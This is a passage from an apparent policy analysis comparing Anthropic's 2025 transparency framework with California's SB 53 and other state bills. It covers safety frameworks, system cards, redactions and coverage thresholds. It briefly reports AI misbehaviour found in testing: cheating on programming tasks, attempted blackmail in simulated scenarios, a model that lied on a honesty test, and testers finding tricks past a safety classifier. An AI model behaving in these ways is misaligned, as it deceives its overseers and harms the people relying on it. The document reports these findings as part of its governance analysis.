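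If the 2025 framework had been law, it would have allowed nearly all of this. It does not require a company to pause or to keep any particular safeguard. Anthropic would have had to follow its stated process for changes, which required the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and then post the new policy. With each new model, it would also have had to publish a system card and certify that it complied with the new, weaker policy.

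Version 3.0 of the RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons, as Williams and Freund noted, and Anthropic did not explain why. The 2025 framework lists both, so if it had been law, Anthropic would have had to keep them in the RSP or cover them in another document. This list of risks is the only part of the proposal that limits what a company can remove, and the proposal sets no minimum for how well the company must deal with each risk.

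The public would also have learned less if Anthropic had done only the minimum under the 2025 framework, which requires neither the list of changes nor the long explanation it published. California's SB 53 is slightly stricter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This at least makes it harder to weaken a policy without anyone noticing.

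### The split between the RSP and the legal framework

SB 53's rule on changes probably did not apply to the February rewrite, because Anthropic was complying with that law through its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Anthropic said this framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of hacking, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. It also covers how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to safety incidents.

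There are good reasons to keep the law and the RSP as separate documents. They define "catastrophic" differently. An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature put the legal threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while Anthropic uses the word in the RSP for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence. The RSP also changes often. The changelog in the July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions issued between April and July 2026. If the RSP were the legal document, lawyers would have to review every change, and the company might become reluctant to promise anything the law did not require.

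The split also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. Gallagher made this complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies. She described the compliance framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. She wrote that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because Anthropic had designed it to be easy to satisfy.

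The law therefore protects less than Anthropic suggested it would. In July 2025, Anthropic said a transparency law would prevent companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. In December, it said SB 53 ensured that companies could not abandon their commitments "quietly". Two months later, Anthropic openly gave up the central commitment of its RSP. The law had not required it to do so openly, and the disclosures that the law does require were in a different document.

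### The Midas Project's criticism and the case for flexibility

Gallagher called the old RSP the strongest safety commitment that any frontier company had made, but she objected more broadly to companies writing the rules and then judging whether they had followed them. A company can escape a rule without changing it by arguing that it does not apply. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a policy against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a programming model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some safeguards that its policy appeared to require for a model so skilled at hacking. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work autonomously for long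 periods. No independent body could decide before the release whether the policy required them.

Gallagher also cited an opposing view from the policy analyst Dean Ball, who has said that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to know what the best standards are. Anthropic's experience supports him on testing. The first RSP required full tests every three months, a fixed share of computing power for drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold safety margin below each threshold. Anthropic dropped all three after thirteen months. It had found that frequent testing took time its teams could have spent improving the tests, and that nobody yet knew how large the margin should be. If Congress had copied the first RSP into a statute, companies might still be following those rules.

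Strict rules can also make a company less honest with itself. Karnofsky, whom Gallagher quotes, said the old RSP had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked dangerous abilities, because any other conclusion might force a very costly delay. He did not think Anthropic had given in to that pressure. A legal penalty would probably increase it if the company still judged its own models.

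These arguments justify letting companies change their methods, but they are much weaker support for letting a company decide alone how much protection is enough or check its own compliance. Gallagher prefers the model used in financial accounting, where an expert private body, rather than legislators or the audited companies, writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. She noted that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and license competing private regulators to work out how to meet them.

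Anthropic's explanation for weakening the RSP also supports a stronger law than the one it proposed in 2025. It said it could not accept costly safeguards while its competitors did without them. A statute that required the same level of protection from everyone would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies that American law can reach, but one that only required everyone to publish a policy would not. Anthropic wrote in the new RSP that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether that case is good enough.

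## What would a covered developer have to write, publish and certify?

Anthropic's July 2025 framework is a two-page outline that would require covered developers to write a Secure Development Framework (SDF), publish system cards and certify compliance. It leaves several important terms undefined, as is normal in an outline. A bill based on it would have to define them, and those definitions would determine how much the public learns.

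### The risks an SDF has to cover

Anthropic defined catastrophic risks as "specific threats" that are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and "significant harm" caused by models acting autonomously against the intent of their developers and users. An SDF must explain how the company assesses and mitigates "unreasonable" catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's definition has no threshold for how much harm is catastrophic. California's SB 53 sets one at 50 people or $1 billion, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts serious injuries as well as deaths. Nobody can predict whether an attack would hurt 40 people or 60, but companies can use that threshold to judge roughly what size of disaster to plan for. Under Anthropic's definition, each company would decide that for itself.

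The definition also leaves out most hacking. SB 53 covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, regardless of what the user wanted. Anthropic's version counts an attack only if the model acts against the intent of its "developers and users". The spies who used Claude Code in September 2025 wanted it to break into computers, but Anthropic did not. The wording could require the model to act against the intent of both groups or only one, so it is unclear whether such a case counts.

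The two-page framework has a closed definition, but in the post that introduced it, Anthropic wrote that the risks in an SDF "must include" weapons and misaligned autonomy. A legislator working from the post could therefore add hacking without contradicting it.

### The seven minimum standards

The framework lists seven minimum standards for an SDF. The company must:

1. identify the model or models that the SDF applies to;
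2. describe how it plans to assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, including the standards, capability tests and safeguards it will use;
3. describe its process for changing the SDF;
4. name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for carrying out the SDF;
5. describe how employees can raise concerns about the SDF, and how the company protects them from retaliation;
6. confirm separately, before releasing a frontier model, that it has implemented the SDF and related policies;
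7. keep copies of SDFs and their updates for at least five years.

The first five are things to write in the document, and the last two are things to do. Only the second deals directly with the danger from a model.

SB 53 has a longer list, requiring a large developer to describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessments, protection of unreleased model weights, and risks from using a model inside the company. The developer has nearly as much freedom in what it writes about each one as it would under Anthropic's framework. But a company that never uses outside assessors would have to address that subject publicly, while Anthropic's framework would let the company omit it.

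Anthropic did not say who should receive the confirmation in the sixth standard or whether the public should see it. It might be a note in the company's own files, or the same thing as the public certificate that the framework requires elsewhere.

The seventh covers only SDFs. An investigator looking into a release three years later could find out what the company had promised at the time, but would also need the test records to check whether it had kept the promise. The framework does not require companies to keep those records.

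### What the company has to publish

A covered developer would have three continuing duties to the public. The first is to post the SDF under which it is "currently developing and evaluating models" in an easy-to-find place on its own website. This wording suggests that the public could read the SDF while a model was still in training, before it went on sale.

The second duty is to publish a system card, or a similar summary of tests, results and safeguards, when the company releases a new model or adds a "substantial and new capability" to an existing one.

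A card that met only this minimum could be much shorter than the ones Anthropic publishes. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025), released with Claude Opus 4.1 that August, includes results on child safety, political bias, cheating on programming tasks and attempted blackmail in simulated scenarios. Most of these results have little to do with the risks the framework lists.

The addendum also shows how a company's own policy can determine how much there is to report. Anthropic's scaling policy required full tests only for a "notably more capable" model, and Anthropic judged that Opus 4.1 did not meet that description. It still ran automated tests for dangerous abilities and published the results. A less forthcoming company with the same policy could have run no new tests and said in its card that none were due.

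The third duty is to certify on a public website that the company is complying with its SDF, and to describe the safeguards it has put in place as a result. Anthropic did not initially say how often a company must certify, but its June 2026 proposal made this a yearly certificate addressed to a government agency (Anthropic, 2026).

Such a certificate depends on how the company interprets its own document. The best example so far is OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI was "confident in our compliance" with the act. In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI interpreted its policy narrowly, as exempting models that could not work alone for long periods. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure this ability, so it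 relied on indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same policy and did not find it ambiguous. OpenAI may have been sincere, and may always have meant the policy that way. But it published the clarification at the same time as the model it applied to, so the clarification could not serve as a rule set in advance. Anthropic's framework would not prevent this. It would forbid intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and a sincere but generous reading of an unclear rule is probably neither.

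### What the company may leave out

Anthropic would let a company redact three kinds of information from an SDF or system card: trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything whose disclosure would "materially compromise" public safety or the model's security. In the public version, the company would have to briefly identify each omission and justify it.

The introductory post describes narrower redactions for system cards. It mentions only information that could compromise public safety or the model's safety and security, not business secrets. For SDFs, it allows "reasonable redaction protections for sensitive information". The post leaves out the duty to justify omissions, which would be readers' main protection.

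"Confidential business information" is the most worrying of the three categories because it could describe almost anything a company has not yet published, including an embarrassing test result. SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets but has no broader category like this one. It also requires redactions to be necessary and companies to keep the redacted material for five years, so that an investigator could later check whether the company's stated reason was true. Anthropic's 2025 framework contains neither condition. By June 2026 Anthropic had dropped confidential business information from its list and wanted companies to redact "only as necessary".

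Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold information. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the report on the safeguards it introduced with Claude Opus 4, does not describe the weapons scenarios that Anthropic considered most important. Anthropic explained in one sentence that it did not want to make attempted misuse more likely. That reason is convincing, and the one-sentence explanation would probably satisfy the framework. But readers still cannot judge whether Anthropic picked the right scenarios, and the framework would not give anyone outside the company a right to see the full version.

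### A release from training to update

Suppose an invented company, Alder, is large enough to fall under the rules. Its SDF promises that if a model gives significant help to someone with basic training who is trying to make a dangerous pathogen, Alder will add strong safeguards before releasing the model. Alder trains a model in the spring and tests it in June. The model gives some help with a biological task, so Alder adds safeguards in July and releases the model in August. In November, Alder lets the model operate laboratory software.

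| Stage | What must exist | What the public must see | What Alder may withhold | What Alder decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An SDF, at the latest by release | The SDF that Alder is currently using | Sensitive parts of the SDF, with reasons | Which tests to run, and what "significant" help means |
| Testing | The tests that the SDF promises | Nothing new | The results, until release | Whether the model has crossed the line |
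| Safeguards | The safeguards that the SDF promises, and the separate confirmation | Nothing new | The safeguards, until release | Whether they are strong enough |
| Release | A system card and a certificate of compliance | Both, with a description of the safeguards | Dangerous details and business secrets, with brief reasons | How much detail to give |
| New capability | A new system card, if the capability is "substantial and new" | The new card | The same kinds of detail as before | Whether the capability is substantial and new |

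Alder's judgment matters most in the June test. Suppose Alder gives two groups of volunteers two days to plan how to obtain a biological weapon. One group has only the internet, and the other also has the model. Anthropic has run trials of this kind to find out whether a model helps people more than a web search does. In Alder's trial, the volunteers with the model make fewer mistakes, but none of them produces a workable plan. Alder has to decide whether that is "significant" help, and it does not have to tell anyone about the result while it decides.

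Anthropic faced a similar decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers said it behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed the stronger ASL-3 protections, but applied them as a precaution and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary. OpenAI similarly treated GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking without "definitive evidence" that it was.

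Both companies treated doubt as a reason to add safeguards. The public could rely on Alder to do the same only if its SDF contained that rule. If the SDF promised safeguards only after tests had shown that the model gave significant help, Alder could call the June result inconclusive, release the model without new safeguards, and truthfully certify that it had complied.

In July, Alder adds a classifier, a second model that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic used similar classifiers for Opus 4. In Anthropic's tests, outside participants and staff found a small number of tricks that might get past them. Anthropic fixed the weaknesses these tricks revealed and said that its first version would "almost certainly not be perfect". No safeguard is perfect, so Alder has to decide how many such tricks it can tolerate. The framework would not stop Alder from releasing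 the model with weak safeguards unless Alder's own SDF ruled that out.

Alder would have to disclose the trial, the result and the classifier in its August system card. It could leave out which steps the model had helped with, and most biosecurity experts would probably want it to. Outsiders may first learn from this card that the model had raised any concern about biology. By then anyone can use the model, so the card is more useful for deciding whether to trust Alder's next release than for changing this one.

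### When an old model needs a new system card

In November, Alder connects the model to laboratory software. The model's weights have not changed since August, but it can now do something it could not do before. Under the two-page framework, this looks like a "substantial and new capability", so Alder would have to publish a new card. In the introductory post, the test for updating a card is whether the company has "substantially revised" the model, and Alder could argue that it has not.

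The two versions can also differ in the other direction. If Alder retrained the model to do everything it already did much better, it would have substantially revised the model but could say that no single capability was new. A careful statute would use both tests. In December 2025, Anthropic described its proposal in words closer to the post's, with updates when a company has "substantially modified" a model, a phrase SB 53 also uses.

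SB 53 also leaves the decision to the company, but the company must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a change is big enough. Alder would have had to set its criteria before it knew which answer would be convenient. Anthropic's 2026 version ties the test more closely to risk by requiring a card when a model is materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas than anything the company has released before, or when the company releases a comparably capable model with materially weaker safeguards.

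In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer. Its score on a difficult reasoning test rose to 84.6 percent, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google's policy promised new evaluations for a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If she is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days without a model card. If Google's first answer was right, the question under Anthropic's framework would be whether much better reasoning counts as a new capability or as an improvement to an existing one.

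### What leading companies already did

Anthropic said its proposal would make existing good practice compulsory, which was mostly true of the SDF. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had published policies by December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of internal or external oversight, and a process for updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine described conditions for holding back a release.

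Several of the framework's smaller requirements also came from existing policies. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. Microsoft promised to protect employees from retaliation if they raised concerns. OpenAI published the reasons for its release decisions but reserved the right to redact them to protect safety or intellectual property.

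The companies did not all cover the same risks, though. In METR's comparison, OpenAI and Meta covered chemical and biological weapons but not radiological or nuclear ones, so both would have had to expand their policies to meet Anthropic's definition. Eleven of the twelve policies addressed hacking in some form, but Anthropic's framework would have let the companies drop most of that material.

Developers were much less reliable about publishing system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one in late March 2025, as Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported two weeks later in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish such reports for its most powerful new models, and it made similar promises to the G7 countries and at the Seoul summit. It said it had tested the model and that a report was "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) found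 that a longer report seemed to have appeared only in late June. OpenAI published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model".

These cases are the best support for Anthropic's argument that disclosures should be compulsory so that companies can't withdraw them "as models become more powerful". A company could rewrite its SDF and still comply, but publishing a system card three months late would violate the requirement to publish it "at the time of deployment". Whether GPT-4.1 counted as a frontier model would also depend more on a legal definition than on OpenAI's opinion. California's legislators gave a similar reason for SB 53. They found that publishing frameworks was already industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

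The deadline for system cards needs a clearer definition because it depends on "deployment", which Anthropic did not define. A company could call a widely available model a preview and postpone the card. Google, for example, had tied its fuller Gemini report to the final version of the model while the public was already using an earlier one. SB 53 closes most of this gap by counting a model as deployed once a developer makes it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model.

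## Which developers would be covered?

Anthropic's 2025 framework would apply only to large companies that develop frontier models, and would exempt start-ups and very small companies. Anthropic listed five things for legislators to measure: the computing power used to train the model, the cost of that computing, the model's performance on evaluations, the company's annual revenue, and its spending on research and development (R&D).

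The two-page framework contains no figures. In the post that introduced it, Anthropic gave example thresholds for the company test of about $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending. It said it had discussed these figures internally and asked start-ups for their views on where the thresholds should be. It gave no examples for the model test, so legislators would have had to set the computing power threshold and choose the evaluations themselves.

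Anthropic also left open how the five measures should be combined. It called them a "combination of thresholds", which could mean that a company must exceed all of them or only some. The answer determines whether the rules would cover a lab that spends billions of dollars but sells nothing.

### The thresholds in later laws and bills

The states chose simpler tests. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model, or started to, and had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts too, so a company can't avoid the threshold by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's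 SB 315 have the same two thresholds.

A Massachusetts bill from October 2025, *Senate No. 2630*, used the California thresholds. *Amendment #166 to H5562*, proposed in the state's House in 2026, kept the threshold for models but changed the one for companies. It would count only revenue from AI, and it would also cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on AI R&D. Anthropic's June 2026 Advanced AI Framework used the same dollar figures but set the threshold for computing power ten times lower.

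| Text | Model test | Company test | What a company must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Computing power, computing cost and evaluation performance, with no figures | About $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in R&D or capital spending (examples only) | Unclear |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates | Both |
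| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates | Both |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in gross revenue, with affiliates | Both |
| Massachusetts, 2026 House amendment | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion in AI R&D | The model threshold and one of the company thresholds |
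| Anthropic, 2026 | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than $500 million in annual AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year in AI R&D | The model threshold and one of the company thresholds |

Massachusetts may not adopt any of these rules. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, the Senate put frontier AI rules into an economic development bill in July, but the House version has none. In early December a conference committee was still negotiating, and the bill will fail if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January 2027.

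In California and New York, a company that has a frontier model but falls below the revenue threshold still has some duties. It must publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents, and it may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not have to write a safety framework or publish the results of any risk tests. These duties are rather weak, because the civil penalties for breaking them apply only to large developers. Anthropic's 2025 framework has no such middle tier, so a company would have either all of the framework's duties or none.

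### How many models the thresholds catch

The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 operations greatly affects how many models exceed the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates how much computing power was used to train well-known models. According to CSIS, as of May 2026 Epoch listed three models above 10^26 operations (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4) and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. The European Union also uses 10^25 as the threshold for its strictest duties.

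CSIS concluded that the California and New York thresholds would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI, which is probably too few. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework because of SB 53, and it would have had little reason to do so if it thought none of its models was above the threshold. Developers often keep their training figures secret, so Epoch has to estimate them, and its list can omit models for which it has too little information.

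SB 53 does not require a company to publish how much computing power it used, so if a company publishes no safety framework, an outsider may be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is exempt. New York and Illinois partly solve this by requiring large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state before they develop or operate a frontier model there. This will give the state a list of the companies that consider themselves covered. Anthropic's 2025 framework has no such requirement, so a company that wrongly thought it was exempt could publish nothing without anyone noticing.

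### How "and" and "or" change the result

A standard that applies only to companies above both thresholds covers fewer companies than one that applies to companies above either, even when the figures are the same. Under the first, a company is exempt if it falls short of just one threshold.

Anthropic's proposals leave unclear whether the rules would cover a developer that is large on only one financial measure. Its 2025 post gave $100 million in revenue "or" $1 billion in R&D or capital spending as possible thresholds. If exceeding one of them is enough, the rules would cover a hypothetical lab that spends $2 billion a year on R&D but has no revenue. The two-page framework exempts small companies based on "either an annual revenue or aggregate R&D expenditure threshold". If a company is exempt whenever it is small on either measure, the same lab would be exempt because it has no revenue.

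Those two readings of the same word give opposite results for the same figures. Anthropic may instead have meant that legislators should pick one of the measures, in which case Birch's duties would depend on their choice. The 2026 framework removed this ambiguity by stating two criteria, both of which a company must meet to be covered, and putting the "or" inside the second.

The next table applies the later thresholds to five developers. OpenAI and DeepSeek are real, and the figures for the other three are invented.

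| Developer | Figures | Large developer in California, New York and Illinois? | Massachusetts amendment? | Anthropic's 2026 framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, an established lab, with GPT-4.5 | More than 10^26 operations by Epoch's estimate; revenue in the billions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Birch, a lab with no product | 2 × 10^26 operations; no revenue; $2 billion in AI R&D | No | Yes | Yes |
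| DeepSeek, a low-cost Chinese lab, with R1 | Reported training cost of $6 million, or very roughly 6 × 10^24 operations | No | No | No |
| Cedar, a foreign company that lets anyone download its model | 2 × 10^26 operations; $300 million in AI revenue; $400 million in AI R&D | No | No | No |
| Dogwood, a retailer with a small AI business | 2 × 10^26 operations; $40 billion in revenue, including $50 million from AI; $400 million in AI R&D | Yes | No | No |

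#### The lab with no revenue

Birch illustrates the biggest weakness in the enacted state laws. It has trained a model twice as large as the threshold and spends more on AI than most companies, but it would have only the lighter duties. An earlier version of New York's act would have covered it fully. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined a large developer by its total spending on computing for frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million. New York replaced this with California's revenue test when it amended the act.

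Given the cost of training, a revenue test would probably exempt mostly the wrong companies. California's failed SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with a computing cost of $100 million, which gives a rough price for a frontier training run in 2024. A company that funds such a run from its own sales will nearly always have more than $100 million in revenue, and probably more than $500 million. So most companies with a frontier model but little revenue are funded by rich investors. These companies can afford to write a safety framework, and they are under pressure to release a product soon.

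The state tests also use the previous year's revenue. If Birch released its first product in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, it would not become a large developer until January 2028. Until then, it could release several models without publishing a risk assessment. But if a large company controlled Birch, the affiliate rule would make Birch a large developer from the start.

#### The cheap but capable model

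DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and let anyone download it. Its reported training cost was about $6 million. At SB 1047's ratio of $100 million to 10^26 operations, that would buy about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below every threshold in the table. The conversion is crude because the price of computing varies, but the estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly 17 for the state laws to cover R1.

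The $6 million also leaves out earlier experiments. CSIS noted that there were hundreds before the final training run and that the total cost seems to have been much higher. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, tries to account for this by covering a developer only if it spent more than $5 million on computing for one model and more than $100 million on computing for its models over the previous twelve months. That is a sensible way to identify a serious developer with a cheap model, but the state would have to find out what the company spent on all its models, which is harder than checking the size of one training run.

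New York tried a different solution and then dropped it. The June 2025 version of its RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. CSIS pointed out that another technique might produce equally capable small models, which the bill would not have covered.

#### The foreign developer

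None of the texts exempts foreign companies. New York's act covers any frontier model built, released or run even partly in the state, so it could apply to Cedar's model if people run it on computers there. Cedar's sales in other countries would also count towards its revenue, since the thresholds are not limited to sales in the state.

Cedar is exempt from the main duties because it is too small, not because it is foreign. Its model may still be dangerous. GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a downloadable model with a dangerous ability. Anthropic's testers found that this Chinese model could write exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Whether the state laws fully cover GLM-5.3's developer depends on its training operations and revenue, not on the model's ability to write exploits.

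Enforcement is the larger difficulty. A foreign company that wants American customers has a reason to comply, but one that posts its model online and has no staff or money in the United States can probably ignore a fine, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in June 2025 that no American law would matter if "bad actors abroad" built a catastrophic model. His point is right about that case, but it is a weak argument against rules for companies that American courts can reach.

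#### The large company with a minor model

Dogwood is a large developer under the state laws only because of its revenue from groceries and furniture. The Massachusetts amendment and Anthropic's 2026 framework count only AI revenue and AI R&D, and Dogwood has too little of either to qualify. If its model had taken 2 × 10^25 operations to train, the state laws would not cover Dogwood at all.

It is not obvious which treatment is better. Dogwood can easily afford to comply, and its model is as large as Cedar's or Birch's. But a company that makes its money elsewhere can more easily keep a risky model off the market. Counting only AI revenue also creates an accounting problem. If a company adds a chatbot to an office program and raises the subscription price, someone has to decide how much of the subscription is AI revenue.

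Most companies that use AI are not covered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advised that companies in New York that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers. The answer is less clear for a start-up that downloads a very large model and trains it a little further. The laws count both the original training and any later fine-tuning, so the finished model would be over the threshold. But California and New York define a developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", so the start-up is probably exempt unless it does a very large amount of training itself.

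### Regulating the model or the company

The main reason to regulate developers based on their models is that the danger comes from the models. A small lab might release a dangerous model, but a bank with $50 billion in revenue and no AI lab can't. This approach also exempts large companies that make only harmless models.

Legislators still need something to measure when deciding which developers to cover. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and lists criteria for a good definition. It should be simple, companies should be able to tell before training whether the rules will apply to them, and outsiders should be able to check the result. Computing power is a simple measure that companies can estimate in advance, but it is hard for outsiders to check. Evaluation scores are easier to check because outsiders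 can repeat a test on a public model, but a developer can't know the score before it has trained the model.

Evaluation scores come closest to measuring danger, and Anthropic included them in its 2025 proposal. By 2026 it had settled on computing power and said only that a threshold based on capabilities "may make sense" later. This was probably wise for a statute, because a fixed score on a fixed test soon becomes too easy to reach, as happened with SWE-bench, and a company that wanted to stay exempt would have a reason not to test its model's abilities thoroughly.

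A threshold for computing power also goes out of date. CSIS said that models at 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case the rules should apply only to larger ones, or that better methods might give smaller models the same abilities. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training 2.8 times as efficient each year. If that continued, a developer could match a 10^26 model with a tenth of the computing power after about two and a quarter years. A state that chose 10^26 in late 2025 would be exempting models as capable as the ones it meant to cover by early 2028.

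Governor Newsom raised this concern when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same weakness and adds a revenue test that exempts still more developers. Legislators acknowledged in the bill that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future, and that California might then need another law.

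#### The case for regulating by company

The alternative is entity-based regulation, which Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan discuss in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Under this approach, rules apply to a company because of the kind of company it is, and they cover how it develops AI in general.

Many of a transparency law's requirements already apply to the company as a whole rather than to each model, such as protecting model weights from theft, letting employees raise concerns and naming an officer responsible for safety. The risks from using a model inside the company can also begin before there is a release to regulate.

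A threshold based on company size would also be less likely to become obsolete. If a new method cut the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, many dangerous models would fall below 10^26 operations, but a lab that spent $1 billion a year on AI R&D would still spend that much, probably on more ambitious models. R&D spending is a better measure than revenue for this purpose because it reflects how hard a company is trying to build more capable models, while revenue mainly reflects how many customers it has.

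But a pure size test would impose duties on many companies that pose no catastrophic risk. Capital spending, which Anthropic included in its 2025 examples, is especially indiscriminate, because a company can easily spend $1 billion a year on factories or warehouses. A size test would also miss a small group that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic's 2025 exemption for start-ups assumed that their models were "at low risk" of causing catastrophic harm, which is a reasonable guess only while dangerous abilities are expensive to develop.

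The states' rules apply only when both the model and the company are large. This keeps the number of covered companies low, but a developer that falls below either threshold is not covered. Birch falls below the revenue threshold, and DeepSeek's R1 falls below the one for computing power. Anthropic's 2026 thresholds are better on both counts. The R&D alternative would cover Birch, and the lower threshold for models leaves more room for improvements in efficiency. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 gains a little over two years, though R1 would still fall below it.

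#### Who can change the thresholds

Any fixed number will need revision, so it matters who can revise it. The European Union's arrangement is the most flexible of those CSIS compared. Its AI Office can directly designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, which subjects the model to the strictest duties. That could cover a future model like R1, though a small developer would not know in advance whether the office would designate its model.

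An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required the attorney general to tell the legislature if smaller developers were creating substantial catastrophic risk and to propose a solution, but extending the law to those developers would have taken a new act. The final version requires a yearly review by the Department of Technology, which can only make recommendations. In its 2025 post, Anthropic asked for periodic review without saying who should do it. In 2026, it proposed that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year and suggested that the agency might also have some power to write rules.

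A yearly recommendation to a legislature is too slow for a cheap model with dangerous abilities. If the law starts to cover its developer a year after people have downloaded the model, it can require paperwork but can't undo the release. A power to designate models would work faster, provided that someone in government is testing models from developers that have no duty to report anything.

### Would the rules protect Anthropic from competition?

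When Amodei called for a federal transparency standard in June 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason accused Anthropic of trying to hold back its rivals. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that people should be suspicious whenever the head of an established company asks for regulation. Rules can make it harder for new companies to enter a market, which leaves existing ones with less competition and less reason to improve their products.

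This does happen in other industries, and Anthropic clearly had an interest in the outcome. But the article appeared a month before Anthropic published its framework, and the accusation does not fit the framework well. The framework would not keep anyone off the market, since companies would not need a licence or approval to release a model. Start-ups below the thresholds would have no duties. Anthropic would have to comply, along with OpenAI, Google and its other large rivals.

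The state laws also put most of the burden on the largest companies. A California Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. New York requires large frontier developers to pay the state's costs of administering its act, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. In Illinois, only large developers have to hire an auditor.

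Reason quoted Mittelsteadt disputing Amodei's view of the risks and opposing fifty different state laws. But Mittelsteadt also said that national transparency regulation was "absolutely the way to go", and Anthropic proposed something close to that the following month. He disagreed with Amodei mostly about letting the states legislate in the meantime.

#### The companies just above the threshold

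The objection is stronger for medium-sized companies than for start-ups. If complying cost every company $2 million a year, that would be 0.004 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, 0.4 percent for one with $500 million, and 2 percent for one with $100 million. Also, Anthropic and OpenAI had already done much of this work voluntarily, while a growing rival would have to start from nothing at about the time it became a serious competitor.

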